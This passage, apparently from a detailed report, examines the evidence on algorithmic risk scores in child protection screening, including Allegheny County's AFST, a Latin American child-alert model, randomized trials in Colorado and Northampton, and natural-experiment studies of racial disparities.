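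Version 2's flags were right far more often than the imaginary tool's, although Version 2 had a slightly lower AUC. Its designers tested only investigated referrals, followed families for two years instead of three months, and counted the removal of any child in the household. About 21 percent of the test referrals were followed by such a removal, so a flag was much more likely to be right.

A tool with the same accuracy would produce a larger share of wrong flags in a place with fewer removals. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report an AUC of 0.762 for a similar model in a large county in the western United States, where about 2 percent of children entered care within two years of a referral. Suppose a tool there flagged 54 percent of the cases that ended in removal and 16 percent of the others, as Version 2 did in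 its test. Of every 1,000 cases, it would flag about 11 correctly and more than 150 wrongly. A state that adopts Allegheny's threshold could therefore get a very different mix of correct and wrong flags.

Equal scores can also carry different risks for different groups. Among investigated cases with a score of 20 in the corrected copy of Version 1, half of those involving Black children led to a removal, compared with 30 percent of those involving White children. A White child with a 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with an 18. The model seems to have exaggerated the risk to White children, but the gap might instead reflect courts removing Black children too readily.

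These Allegheny figures come only from old cases that the county had investigated, except for Version 1's flag rates, which covered all referrals. To check the model on referrals closed without investigation, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at families who soon had another referral that the county did investigate. The model still seemed to perform well, but they called the analysis preliminary. Conditions also change after a test. The designers trained Version 2 on referrals up to July 2014, and at the end of that year Pennsylvania changed its definitions of maltreatment and required more people to report it. While Version 1 was in use, the county's records of public benefits and mental health diagnoses changed so much that they no longer matched the data used to build the model. A test on stored records cannot detect that kind of failure, so an agency has to keep checking the model while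 it is in use.

### Whether the scores track injuries

The AFST's designers worked with doctors at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children, to test whether the scores track danger and not only official decisions. They linked the hospital's records to those of 64,371 children named in referrals. About a quarter had visited the hospital's emergency department or been admitted.

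The first results, in the county's 2017 report, showed that children with higher scores were more likely to have had a hospital visit for an injury, as expected. Physical assaults led to hospital visits for 3.14 percent of children who scored 20 and 0.18 percent of those who scored 1. For self-inflicted injuries among children aged 7 to 17, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. The rates for accidental falls, which happen in safe homes too, were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. But the researchers used the highest score each child ever received, even if the injury came first. An injury can prompt a referral, and each referral gives a child another chance to get a high score.

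For Version 2, they also counted only hospital visits that came after a referral. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a visit for children with a high-risk referral divided by the odds for other referred children. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Cancer serves as a placebo test, because a score that tracks maltreatment should be unrelated to cancer.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
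|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Higher scores were associated with more injuries in both groups, but the association was weaker for Black children. The scores passed the placebo test for Black children but not for the others, whose odds ratio for cancer was about as large as their ratio for abusive injuries. That cancer ratio has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps high-scoring families were sicker in general or used this hospital more. The county's own table does not fully support its conclusion that the tool was identifying "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only."

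Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2020, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*. Abuse-related injuries sent 2 in 1,000 high-risk children to the hospital, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 low-risk children, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*. This time the researchers found no link between the risk ranking and cancer. The tenfold difference in injuries is good evidence that the ranking tracks some real harm, although 998 of every 1,000 high-risk children had no such injury on record.

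Studies elsewhere had similar results. Mathematica reports in *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* that another model's risk scores for children in San Diego County had no relationship with hospital visits unrelated to maltreatment. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* describes a model built from data on New Zealand children born in 2010 and tested on those born in 2011. Half of the children who later went to the hospital with a maltreatment injury had been in the top 10 percent for risk at birth, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. Half of those who died from injuries had also been in that group.

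Hospital records are a better check on the model than removals alone, but they fit Allegheny's screening decisions poorly. Screeners there decide about neglect referrals, and a child who misses school or lives in a filthy home may never have an injury that needs a doctor. Deaths and near-deaths are too rare to make up for this. The designers could score only 18 referrals made more than 50 days before such an event, and half of those referrals scored 15 or higher.

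### A national model with an AUC of 0.94

Hotline models rank families whom someone has already reported. Ranking a whole population is easier, because most children are at very low risk and the model can place them near the bottom. This helps explain how a national child-alert system in Latin America reached an AUC of 0.94.

The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, examined the system in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry in charge of social policy, after the institution that had funded the system pushed for an audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country. The model used 280 variables from seven government sources to predict which of 3.9 million children would enter a protection program that separates children from their families. About 3 children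 in 1,000 entered the program. Each month, local childhood offices in pilot areas received alerts about the children whose scores were in the top 5 percent.

At the threshold for alerts, the model detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated and missed about one in four. That rate is consistent with its AUC of 0.94. If scores follow bell curves, a model with that AUC should catch about 70 percent of cases when it flags 5 percent of children. But a caseworker who hears "94 percent accurate" would expect far fewer misses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the AUC misleading and recommend that caseworkers see the detection rate instead.

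The detection rate leaves out false alarms, which are much more common than misses. If the published rates hold for the whole population, the model flags 5,000 of every 100,000 children, of whom about 220 are later separated and 4,780 are not. Only about one alert in 23 is correct. That may be acceptable if an alert leads to an offer of help, but would be hard to defend if an alert led to a compulsory investigation. The table converts each model's published rates into numbers per 1,000 cases.

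| Model and test | Cases with a removal | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary hotline tool, three months | 54 | 27 | 123 | 27 |
| AFST Version 1, all referrals, two years | 97 | 54 | 186 | 43 |
| AFST Version 2, investigated referrals, two years | 211 | 113 | 125 | 98 |
| Latin American model, all children | 3 | 2 | 48 | 1 |

The AUC was high partly because the developers had tried five possible outcomes and picked the one the model predicted best. That outcome was entry into a separation program, but many children suffer serious harm without entering one. The test also left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children whose records had no information about their parents, so the model scored these children every month with unknown accuracy.

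The auditors also found large differences between groups. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction, and scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell. Indigenous children got higher predicted risks even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Eticas was not a neutral observer, because it had publicly warned when the government announced the system that the system would work as a poverty detector. But it had unusually broad access to the data, and its figures are specific enough to take seriously.

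### Case notes and more complex models

Administrative records leave out much of what social workers know, so a model that also uses their notes might predict better. *Machine Learning in Children's Services* (2020), by the English research center What Works for Children's Social Care, tested this idea with four councils. The study used past cases to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. Some models used only structured data, while others also used text from reports and assessments.

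None of the models reached the standard of accuracy the researchers had set in advance. On average, they missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding text from the notes did not reliably help. Small councils have few serious cases for a model to learn from, which may explain part of the failure. The text methods were also much cruder than current language models, so the result doesn't show how much a newer system could learn from the same notes. A newer system would still need to pass its own test. Japan's government has since shelved a national child protection tool after poor test results.

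The Fragile Families Challenge tested more broadly how well anyone can predict what happens to a family. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, who describe it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

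The best entries explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and hardship, and only about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. They were barely better than the organizers' benchmark, a simple regression with four variables. Child removal was not one of the outcomes, and it may be easier to predict because an agency's own history affects it. But the Allegheny tests showed a similar pattern: LASSO did as well as more complex methods once the designers had fixed the split. An agency choosing a model has good reason to ask how much accuracy it would lose by using only a few variables that a parent or judge could understand.

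### Whether the alternatives do worse

A model that is often wrong may still be better than the method an agency used before. Allegheny County says that its ethics review approved the tool partly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time, and that not using the most accurate measure would raise ethical problems of its own.

The designers first compared the AFST with published results for California's Structured Decision Making tool. The manual tool rated 7 percent of its sample as very high risk, and 13 percent of that group had a removal within 18 months. Of the 7 percent that the AFST ranked highest, 36 percent had a removal within two years. The designers emphasized the ratio of the top group's removal rate to the bottom group's, which was 23 for the AFST and 9 for the manual tool. But removals were more common overall in Allegheny. Compared with the average in each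 place, the top group's rate was about 4 times as high for the AFST and 2.6 times as high for the manual tool. The samples also came from different states, and the manual tool was designed to predict repeated maltreatment, not removal. The later California study, in which a model also predicted better than the manual tool, is stronger evidence because both rated children in the same state.

The model also did better than simple rules. A rule that flagged any family with at least two referrals in the past year would have flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of those led to a removal within two years. When the model flagged the same number, 27 percent led to a removal. Three other rules did about as badly as the first. These rules were weak comparisons, though, and a regression with four well-chosen variables, like the benchmark in the Fragile Families Challenge, would have been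 a harder test.

There is good reason to doubt unaided judgment. Chouldechova and colleagues cite decades of research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which statistical formulas usually predicted better than experts. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites studies showing that caseworkers differ widely in how they judge a family's risk and stay in the job less than two years on average.

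Allegheny's own figures allow a rough comparison between the model and human screeners. Before the tool, screeners investigated about 48 percent of neglect referrals, and these accounted for roughly 70 percent of the removals that followed within two years. The two highest risk groups in Version 1 made up 51 percent of all referrals and accounted for 80 percent of removals. The model did better, but by less than the comparisons with checklists and simple rules might suggest. Both removal figures are imperfect measures of accuracy, because the model's 80 percent includes cases that the designers used to build it, and the screeners' 70 percent is higher partly because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

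Haim and Vaithianathan made a similar comparison in their western county. They found that staff decisions predicted removal poorly and that a policy based on the scores would have done better. Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST. The comparison also favors the model because it measures staff by how well they predicted removal, while the law there requires them to consider whether a child faces imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. The model doesn't use the current allegation, so if a caller described a new and serious danger in a family with no history, the score would not reflect it.

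Successful help also distorts the comparison between the models and staff. If a screener sends a family for investigation and the help that follows prevents a child's removal from home, an accuracy test counts the screener's decision as a false alarm.

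## Randomized trials: what happens when workers see a score

A randomized trial does not have this problem, because it compares what happens to children when workers see a score with what happens when they don't. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after Allegheny's launch, so they had to assume that nothing else important had changed. A trial doesn't need that assumption, because a computer decides by chance which families' scores the staff can see, and the two groups should otherwise be alike. Two such trials, one at a Colorado hotline and one among investigation supervisors in Pennsylvania, followed the children afterward. Both found benefits, but the staff in each used the scores quite differently.

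### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) worked with one of Colorado's largest counties, using a tool they had not designed. State law requires small teams to make screening decisions. A team of about four to six workers hears an account of the call, checks the family's history and discusses the case until everyone agrees. The county investigates about 30 percent of the children referred to it.

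The tool resembled Allegheny's. It predicted removal within two years, gave scores from 1 to 20 and had an AUC of 0.76. The chance of removal was 14 percent for a child with a score of 15 and 48 percent for a child with a score of 20. The model did not use the current allegation, and workers could already look up nearly all the information it did use. No score triggered a default decision. Managers encouraged the teams to check the tool, but checking it was optional.

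The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The software randomized households, generally through the children's mother, and a family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. Because 61 percent of the children in the control group had another referral, randomizing each call separately would have put many families in both groups. The same teams handled both groups but saw no score for control families. When a score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes for 73 percent of children, so they looked at it in most cases.

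The randomization did not go entirely to plan. A coding error overwrote the status of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. The correction then gave siblings with no recorded mother the wrong odds of being in the control group. A group of three, for example, had a 1 in 8 chance instead of 1 in 2. The researchers adjusted for this, and the control group and the group with scores looked similar on the characteristics they checked. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the group with scores. Under the least favorable assumption about children who switched, the main benefit shrinks by about a fifth and is no longer statistically significant.

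### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records that the tool's developers never had. They started counting 30 days after the referral, since an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. Their harm index combines six kinds of hospital visit: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or other substances, diagnosed maltreatment, and assaults or self-harm.

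In the latest version of the paper, access to scores lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.091. That is about a tenth of the difference between children in foster care and other referred children, which is about 0.5 standard deviations. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent. A 2025 draft reported a 29 percent drop, a figure that still appears in some listings of the paper. The table compares the two versions, with intervals for the percentages calculated from the published estimates.

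| | 2025 draft | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431, referred in the trial's first year | All 4,681 |
| Kinds of visit in the harm index | 5 | 6 |
| Change in the harm index | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| Change in injury admissions | −29% | −21% |
| 90% interval for injury admissions | about −47% to −10% | about −40% to −2% |

The draft left out children referred late in the trial because their hospital records covered only a few months. That was sensible, but the researchers had not planned the exclusion in advance, so the newer figure is safer to rely on. It is also less certain. The p-value for injuries is 0.068, so a conventional 95 percent interval would include no effect. The result for the whole index is slightly stronger, with a p-value of 0.046, but the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the different visits.

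Much of the benefit came from preventing very bad outcomes for a few children. Access to scores prevented about two-thirds of the cases in the worst 1 percent of the harm index, or roughly 20 children. Preventing serious harm to 20 children would be a large achievement for a tool that cost about $280,000 over two years. But a result that depends on so few children could be quite different in a second trial.

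The evidence mostly suggests that families were not avoiding hospitals for fear of another report, since less urgent visits did not fall, and neither did the share of children with any hospital visit. For about 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores, the teams looked for a score but could not find one. Those children did no better than the control group, as you would expect if the score itself mattered, but the estimate is too imprecise to prove that it did.

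### Better choices without following the score

The investigation rate stayed the same, both overall and among children with high scores, so the result didn't come from teams investigating more high-scoring families.

An early draft had reported that workers with access to the tool investigated fewer high-risk families and more low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills later traced this pattern to 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool. Scores could not have affected decisions that workers made without seeing them, so any difference between the two groups at those meetings was most likely due to chance. When the researchers excluded these children, the pattern disappeared. They have withdrawn the original result, so the early draft does not support the claim that workers defy algorithms.

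Teams with scores still seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate within each level of risk. Nobody investigated the families whose referrals were closed, so any difference in harm between those closed with and without scores should come from the teams' choices. Harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower among referrals closed by teams with scores, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. When teams had scores, investigators also found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The investigators did not normally see the scores, so the increase probably came from the teams' choices. Among children who scored 16 or more, teams with scores tended to choose those who had recently been to the hospital, even though they could not see medical records.

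Teams closed about 70 percent of referrals, so a fall of 0.06 among those children accounts for 0.042 of the overall fall of 0.050. The investigated group had taken on riskier children, but its average harm did not rise. For this explanation to hold on these figures, investigations must have prevented nearly all the extra harm that the riskier children faced. That could happen if teams caught a few children in extreme danger, which would fit the concentration of benefits in about 20 cases. But both estimates have wide margins of error, and part of the benefit may be due to luck or some other cause.

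Why would a score improve decisions if nobody follows it? The researchers suggest that it saved the teams effort in piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation and the people in the home. The teams' notes did mention siblings, custody and timing slightly more often when a score was available. A simple model shows how this could help. Suppose a child's true risk is r, and the team perceives a noisy version, m = r + ε. The team's best estimate of the risk is

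(1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = Var(r) / [Var(r) + Var(ε)]

and α is the average risk in the population. The noisier the team's impression, the smaller γ becomes, and the more a sensible team falls back on the average. Say the average risk is 10 and this family seems to be a 4. If noise varies as much as true risk does, γ is one-half and the team's estimate is 7. If a clearer view of the history halves the variance of the noise, γ rises to two-thirds and the estimate falls to 6. The investigation rate for high scores need not change, because the gain comes from telling apart families with similar scores.

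The model fits the results, but the researchers chose it partly for that reason. They also found that the benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to the hospital. This could be because scores free up attention, or because those children had more harm to prevent, as they did in the control group. The researchers also acknowledge that any number on the screen might have reminded workers to think about family history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a short written history instead of a score. A parent could also correct a written history more easily than a score.

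### What the trial found about race

Without scores, teams investigated Black children at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other children. With scores, the gap was 13 points smaller, but the standard error of that change is 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Support for the paper's claim of less surveillance of Black children comes from children with below-median scores, among whom the gap fell from 43 points to about 2.

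The trial included only 170 Black children, and fewer still had low scores. The finding held when the researchers left out children whose race was unknown. It was not statistically significant when they added race data from hospital records, or when they used their preregistered analysis, which treats the score as continuous instead of dividing children at the median. The model of noisy judgment plausibly explains a smaller gap. If workers overestimate the average risk to Black children, better information about each family makes them rely less on that average. For now the result is promising, but it comes from a county that is 92 percent White and is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in Pittsburgh.

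The claim that scores reduced harm most among disadvantaged children has a similar weakness. The gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and families with and without food stamps all narrowed, but none of the four changes was statistically significant on its own.

### Whether the model would do better alone

Grimon and Mills could not let the model decide which families to investigate, because Colorado law requires an investigation for certain allegations and forbids one for allegations that do not meet the legal standard. Instead, they simulated the model's decisions by ranking children in the control group by score and marking the top 30 percent for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated.

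Where the model and the team agreed, the researchers already knew the outcome. If the team had investigated a child whom the model would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favors the model, perhaps by a lot. For children whom only the model would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits. Teams with scores did slightly better than the model alone across the realistic part of that range, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that combining the two "would outperform algorithmic automation," but this test of children's health doesn't support a claim that strong. The lack of a significant difference is still informative, given how much the assumptions favored the model. The clearest difference was that the model alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic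 and low-income children for investigation than teams working without scores did.

The researchers also asked whether a default like Allegheny's high-risk rule would have caught children whom the teams missed. Among children who scored 20 and whose referrals the teams closed, later harm in the control group was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a default might have helped them. When teams could see the score, it was only 0.1 above average. Workers who were free to disagree with the score had already picked out most of the children whom a default would have protected. The drop has a p-value of 0.07 and comes from a small part of the sample, but it is a reason to test showing the score alone before adding a default.

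### The Northampton trial

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) tested scores at a later stage, when supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals, the researchers randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score in addition to the usual case records.

Here the score changed decisions as its designers would expect. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care and to receive services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. How reassuring this is depends, as in Colorado, on how many children of each race had scores high enough to affect a decision.

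| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams at the hotline | Supervisors of investigations |
| The decision | Whether to investigate | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Size | 4,681 children | 4,752 child referrals |
| Response to high scores | No rise in investigations | More placements and services |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Fewer new referrals |
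| Foster care | No detectable change | Rose for children at highest risk |

Several things could explain why supervisors followed the score more closely than the Colorado teams did. The teams could not investigate a call that alleged nothing the law counts as maltreatment, however high the score, while a supervisor deciding how closely to watch an open case may have more freedom. Group discussion may also matter, because a team has to persuade all its members before it acts on a score. The Colorado trial offers only weak evidence for this, since the benefits looked larger in bigger teams but the difference could be chance. The two trials also took place in different counties with different staff, and nobody randomized which county got which arrangement. A better test would give the same score to hotline staff in some cases and to investigation supervisors in others.

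Critics of the AFST fear a retraining loop that begins when high scores lead to more removals. Before this trial, that first step was mostly an inference. The rise in placements in Northampton is experimental evidence that showing scores to supervisors can increase removals among the highest-scoring children. If a county then trained a new model on those placements, the model would learn partly from the effects of the old one. This makes Allegheny's practice of hiding scores from investigators look wiser, although Northampton's apparent benefits may depend on showing scores.

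A higher placement rate is not a benefit in itself. Placements at the top of the scale could rise because supervisors noticed dangers they would otherwise have missed, or because the score made them more suspicious of families whose circumstances did not justify it. You need to know whether the children were safer to tell which explanation is right, and the main evidence on that is the fall in new referrals.

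### Fewer referrals or less harm

New referrals are a weak test of whether a model helps. A referral requires someone to notice a child and call the hotline, so a fall in referrals can mean less maltreatment or less reporting. Allegheny County stopped predicting re-referrals because of a similar ambiguity. In 2024, its Department of Human Services wrote that the old re-referral model had lacked "face validity."

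Foster care makes referral counts an even less reliable measure of safety. Imagine 100 high-risk children who each have a 40 percent chance of a new referral in the next year if they stay at home, so that about 40 would be referred again. Suppose that a score leads the county to place 10 more of them in foster care for the whole year, and that nobody reports those 10 again. The expected number falls to 36, a drop of 10 percent, even though none of the homes has become safer. The count would be the same whether foster care helped those 10 children or separated them from their parents for no good reason.

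Services can raise the number of referrals because they bring more professionals into a home, many of whom must report suspected maltreatment. Referrals could therefore rise while children became safer, and a fall despite this extra attention would be more convincing evidence that they were safer. Researchers could count referrals only for the time each child spends at home, separate the reports of doctors and police officers from those of neighbors, and link the children to hospital records.

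The Colorado results suggest that injury admissions and new referrals are not interchangeable measures. Injury admissions fell by an estimated 21 percent, but the share of children with a new referral fell by only 1.8 percentage points from 61 percent, well within the range of chance. Researchers looking only at referrals would have found no clear benefit. Hospital records miss much neglect, but they depend less than referrals do on a parent's reputation with the neighbors.

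### What these trials leave open

Randomization supports the claim that access to scores caused the differences between groups, within the margins of error. It does not show how the scores had their effect, because the researchers did not randomize how much attention workers paid to siblings or how long they talked. The same Colorado teams also handled families with and without scores, so the comparison would have missed any effect of the tool on their work in general, such as making them more skilled or lazier about reading files. The researchers looked for signs that access in some cases affected others on the same day and found none, but a slow loss of skill would take years to appear.

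After 17 months, the Colorado county gave its teams scores for everyone, which ended the comparison. The trial found no effect on removals, but removals were rare enough that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly half. The trial also never retrained the model on decisions that its scores had influenced. Longer trials could follow that feedback loop, but they would require withholding some families' scores from workers for years.

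Neither hospital visits nor new referrals measure what an investigation does to parents. If a mother spends two months afraid of losing her children before the agency closes her case, she counts in the Colorado results only if her child goes to the hospital. The formal model also leaves out the effect on parents, since it assumes that overestimating risk wastes staff time but doesn't harm the child. Colorado's overall investigation rate didn't rise, so parents as a group may have been no worse off, but different families were investigated.

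Trials of this size are too small to measure an effect on deaths. If one referred child in 1,000 died or nearly died of maltreatment, a trial with 4,700 children would include fewer than five such cases on average across both groups. Even hospital visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment were too rare in Colorado to show a clear change. An agency that adopts a tool because a child has died cannot cite either trial as proof that the tool would have prevented the death.

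Both counties were also willing partners. Colorado's workers were trained on cases where following the score would be a mistake, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history. They knew what the model left out and made decisions in groups. An agency that gives the same score to one overworked screener, with a default attached and no training, would be using a different system, which no randomized trial has tested.

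## Natural experiments: effects on investigations, removals and racial gaps

Allegheny's tool does come with a default, and the evidence on it comes from natural experiments, in which researchers use a change that an agency made for its own reasons. The county gave the AFST to its whole intake office at once, so researchers can't compare screeners with and without it. Simply comparing decisions before and after August 2016 would mix the tool's effect with other changes in those years, such as the opioid crisis and a new state law on reporting abuse.

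Difference-in-differences can remove some of that mixture. Researchers subtract the change in one group from the change in another, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the AFST. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), their report, compares the 19 months before the launch with the 18 months from December 2016. Before the launch, staff investigated 53.1 percent of the Black children named in neglect referrals and 43.7 percent of the White children. Afterward, the rates were 50.3 and 42.9 percent. The rate fell by 2.8 points for Black children and 0.8 points for White children, so the gap narrowed by about 2 points.

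To credit the tool with those 2 points, you have to assume that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount (the parallel trends assumption). Because the county used the tool for both groups, the method can show only whether it affected one group more than the other, not whether it raised or lowered investigations overall.

### The gap in investigations

Rittenhouse and colleagues applied this method to 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to September 2019. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and about half did, in a county where 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black referral than a White one. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The investigation rate fell by 4.0 points for Black referrals and 0.7 points for White ones, so nearly all of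 the narrowing came from fewer investigations of Black families.

Some of the original gap reflects differences between the referrals. After the researchers adjusted for the allegation, the type of caller, the children's ages and the risk score, the remaining gap was 6.4 points, and it fell by 3.1 points. To compare scores across the whole period, they calculated the score that the model's third version would have given each referral since 2013.

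The gap fell most among referrals that scored 18 or more, by 6.0 points from 9.2. Investigations also became more common in this group, as expected under the high-risk default. The group's match with the default is only approximate, because staff had seen scores from earlier versions of the model for most of these referrals.

### Whether the gap was already closing

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince mainly used a different method, interrupted time series analysis, which fits a line to the monthly figures before a change and checks whether the level or slope shifts afterward. Their results are a problem for the parallel trends assumption. In the 19 months before the launch, the investigation rate was falling by 0.67 points a month for Black children and 0.22 points a month for White children, so the gap was closing by almost half a point a month without the tool. After the launch, both declines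 stopped. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince write that investigation rates might have fallen further without the AFST, and by the same reasoning the gap might have kept closing.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend of this kind before the launch. But their quarterly estimates are noisy, and the gap was unusually small in the last quarter before the launch. The gap after the launch looks no smaller than it was in that quarter. Their yearly estimates do show a sharp drop in 2016, but the county had no tool for the first seven months of that year.

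The result for high-risk referrals is more convincing than the 3.3-point average. A general trend toward equal treatment would explain the results only if it had been much stronger for families with high scores than for everyone else. The gap also stayed narrower in that group, while the overall gap grew again in later years.

Allegheny County introduced the tool alongside other changes, including the new rule on field screens. It also gave screeners a larger role. Before the launch they mostly gathered information for supervisors, and afterward they recommended a decision themselves. Any estimate of the tool's effect there therefore partly reflects these changes.

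The two Allegheny studies also reached different conclusions about whether screeners became more consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated a racial gap for each of 29 screeners and found that the gaps varied much less after the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals in each period and found no significant change in how much they differed. The first analysis included screeners with as few as 20 referrals in a period, who could show a large gap by chance.

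### Removals, with abuse referrals as a comparison

Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared removals after neglect referrals with removals after abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If the tool reduced the racial gap in removals, it should have done so mainly for neglect referrals, whereas another county measure, such as retraining investigators, should have narrowed the gap for both types of referral.

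The second pattern fits the data better. Among neglect referrals, the share that led to a removal within three months rose by 0.5 percentage points for White referrals and fell by 1.4 points for Black ones, which narrowed the gap by 1.9 points. Among abuse referrals, the gap narrowed by only 0.2 points. Subtracting the abuse change from the neglect change leaves 1.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the adjustments. The researchers' preferred estimate is 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the original gap. The change was again largest among high-risk referrals. Investigators never saw the scores, so the effect presumably came from a change in which families they visited.

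This comparison rests on a weaker assumption than the first one, that the racial gap would have changed equally in abuse and neglect referrals without the tool. A change that applied only to neglect referrals, like the new field screen rule, could still distort the result. The estimate is also imprecise, significant only at the 10 percent level, with a 95 percent interval from almost no change to a narrowing of 3.5 points. The county had deleted most of its older abuse records, so the comparison starts in 2015 and covers only 19 months before the launch.

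Even a perfect hotline tool would leave most of the removal gap in place. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan that attributes at most 19 percent of the unwarranted disparity in foster care placement to hotline screeners' decisions.

### A narrower gap and a better decision

A county could close its racial gap in investigations by failing to investigate Black children who are in danger. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the unwarranted disparity, the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children who face the same risk of future maltreatment. They counted a child as at risk if the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe this outcome for families the county investigated, so they could only estimate a range. The disparity was between 8.8 and 10.4 percentage points before the screening tool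 launched and between 6.2 and 7.2 points afterward.

That is an improvement, though most of the disparity remained. The measure also depends on foster care decisions being fair. If courts place Black children in foster care more readily than White children who face equal danger, then Black children with the same recorded risk as White children are in less danger, and the true disparity is larger than measured.

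The researchers also counted two kinds of error. They called a closed referral a false negative if a removal followed within six months. They called an investigation a false positive if no removal followed in that time or, under a second definition, if the investigator confirmed none of the allegations. The table converts their rates to numbers per 1,000 neglect referrals.

| Per 1,000 neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
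|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a removal followed | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no removal followed | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

False positives and false negatives both became less common for Black and White referrals alike, so the county does not seem to have narrowed the gap by neglecting Black children. Rittenhouse and colleagues emphasize that false negatives fell by 22 percent for White referrals and 11 percent for Black ones, and infer that the tool mostly added high-risk White families to those investigated. But the drop was about 3 per 1,000 in both groups, and the percentages differ because the White rate started lower.

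The totals do not show a trade-off among high-risk referrals, where false negatives fell but investigations that led to no removal became more common. Among lower-scoring referrals, investigations without a removal became less common. The default seems to have caught some cases that screeners would have closed, but also to have led to more investigations of high-scoring families whose children stayed at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the trade-off was probably worthwhile, because those children may have received useful services and missing a case can do great harm. They did not measure the harm an unneeded investigation does to a family, so their conclusion is as much a value judgment as a finding.

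Each of these measures is an imperfect test of whether screening improved. The county has reported that removals after an investigation became less common in every risk group. If so, fewer closed referrals would have ended in a removal even if screeners had learned nothing. The researchers could compare their false positives with those among abuse referrals, which became more common over the same years. They had no similar check for false negatives because the county never closes an abuse referral. Confirmed findings are also of little use as a measure for neglect referrals in Pennsylvania.

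Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used another standard, counting an investigation as accurate if the county opened or continued a case, or if someone referred the child again within two months. The share of investigations that were accurate rose by 2.9 percentage points, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. It rose by 6.5 points for White children and didn't change for Black children. The county made about 24 more accurate decisions to investigate each month, almost all about White children.

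Decisions to close referrals may have become slightly worse. The share of children in closed referrals who had no new referral within two months fell from 84.7 percent before the launch to 83.5 percent after it. That amounts to about 11 more children a month being referred again, roughly two-thirds of them Black, although the change could be due to chance. The drop was largest for children aged 4 to 6, for whom the county had just ended compulsory field screens, so the tool may not have caused it.

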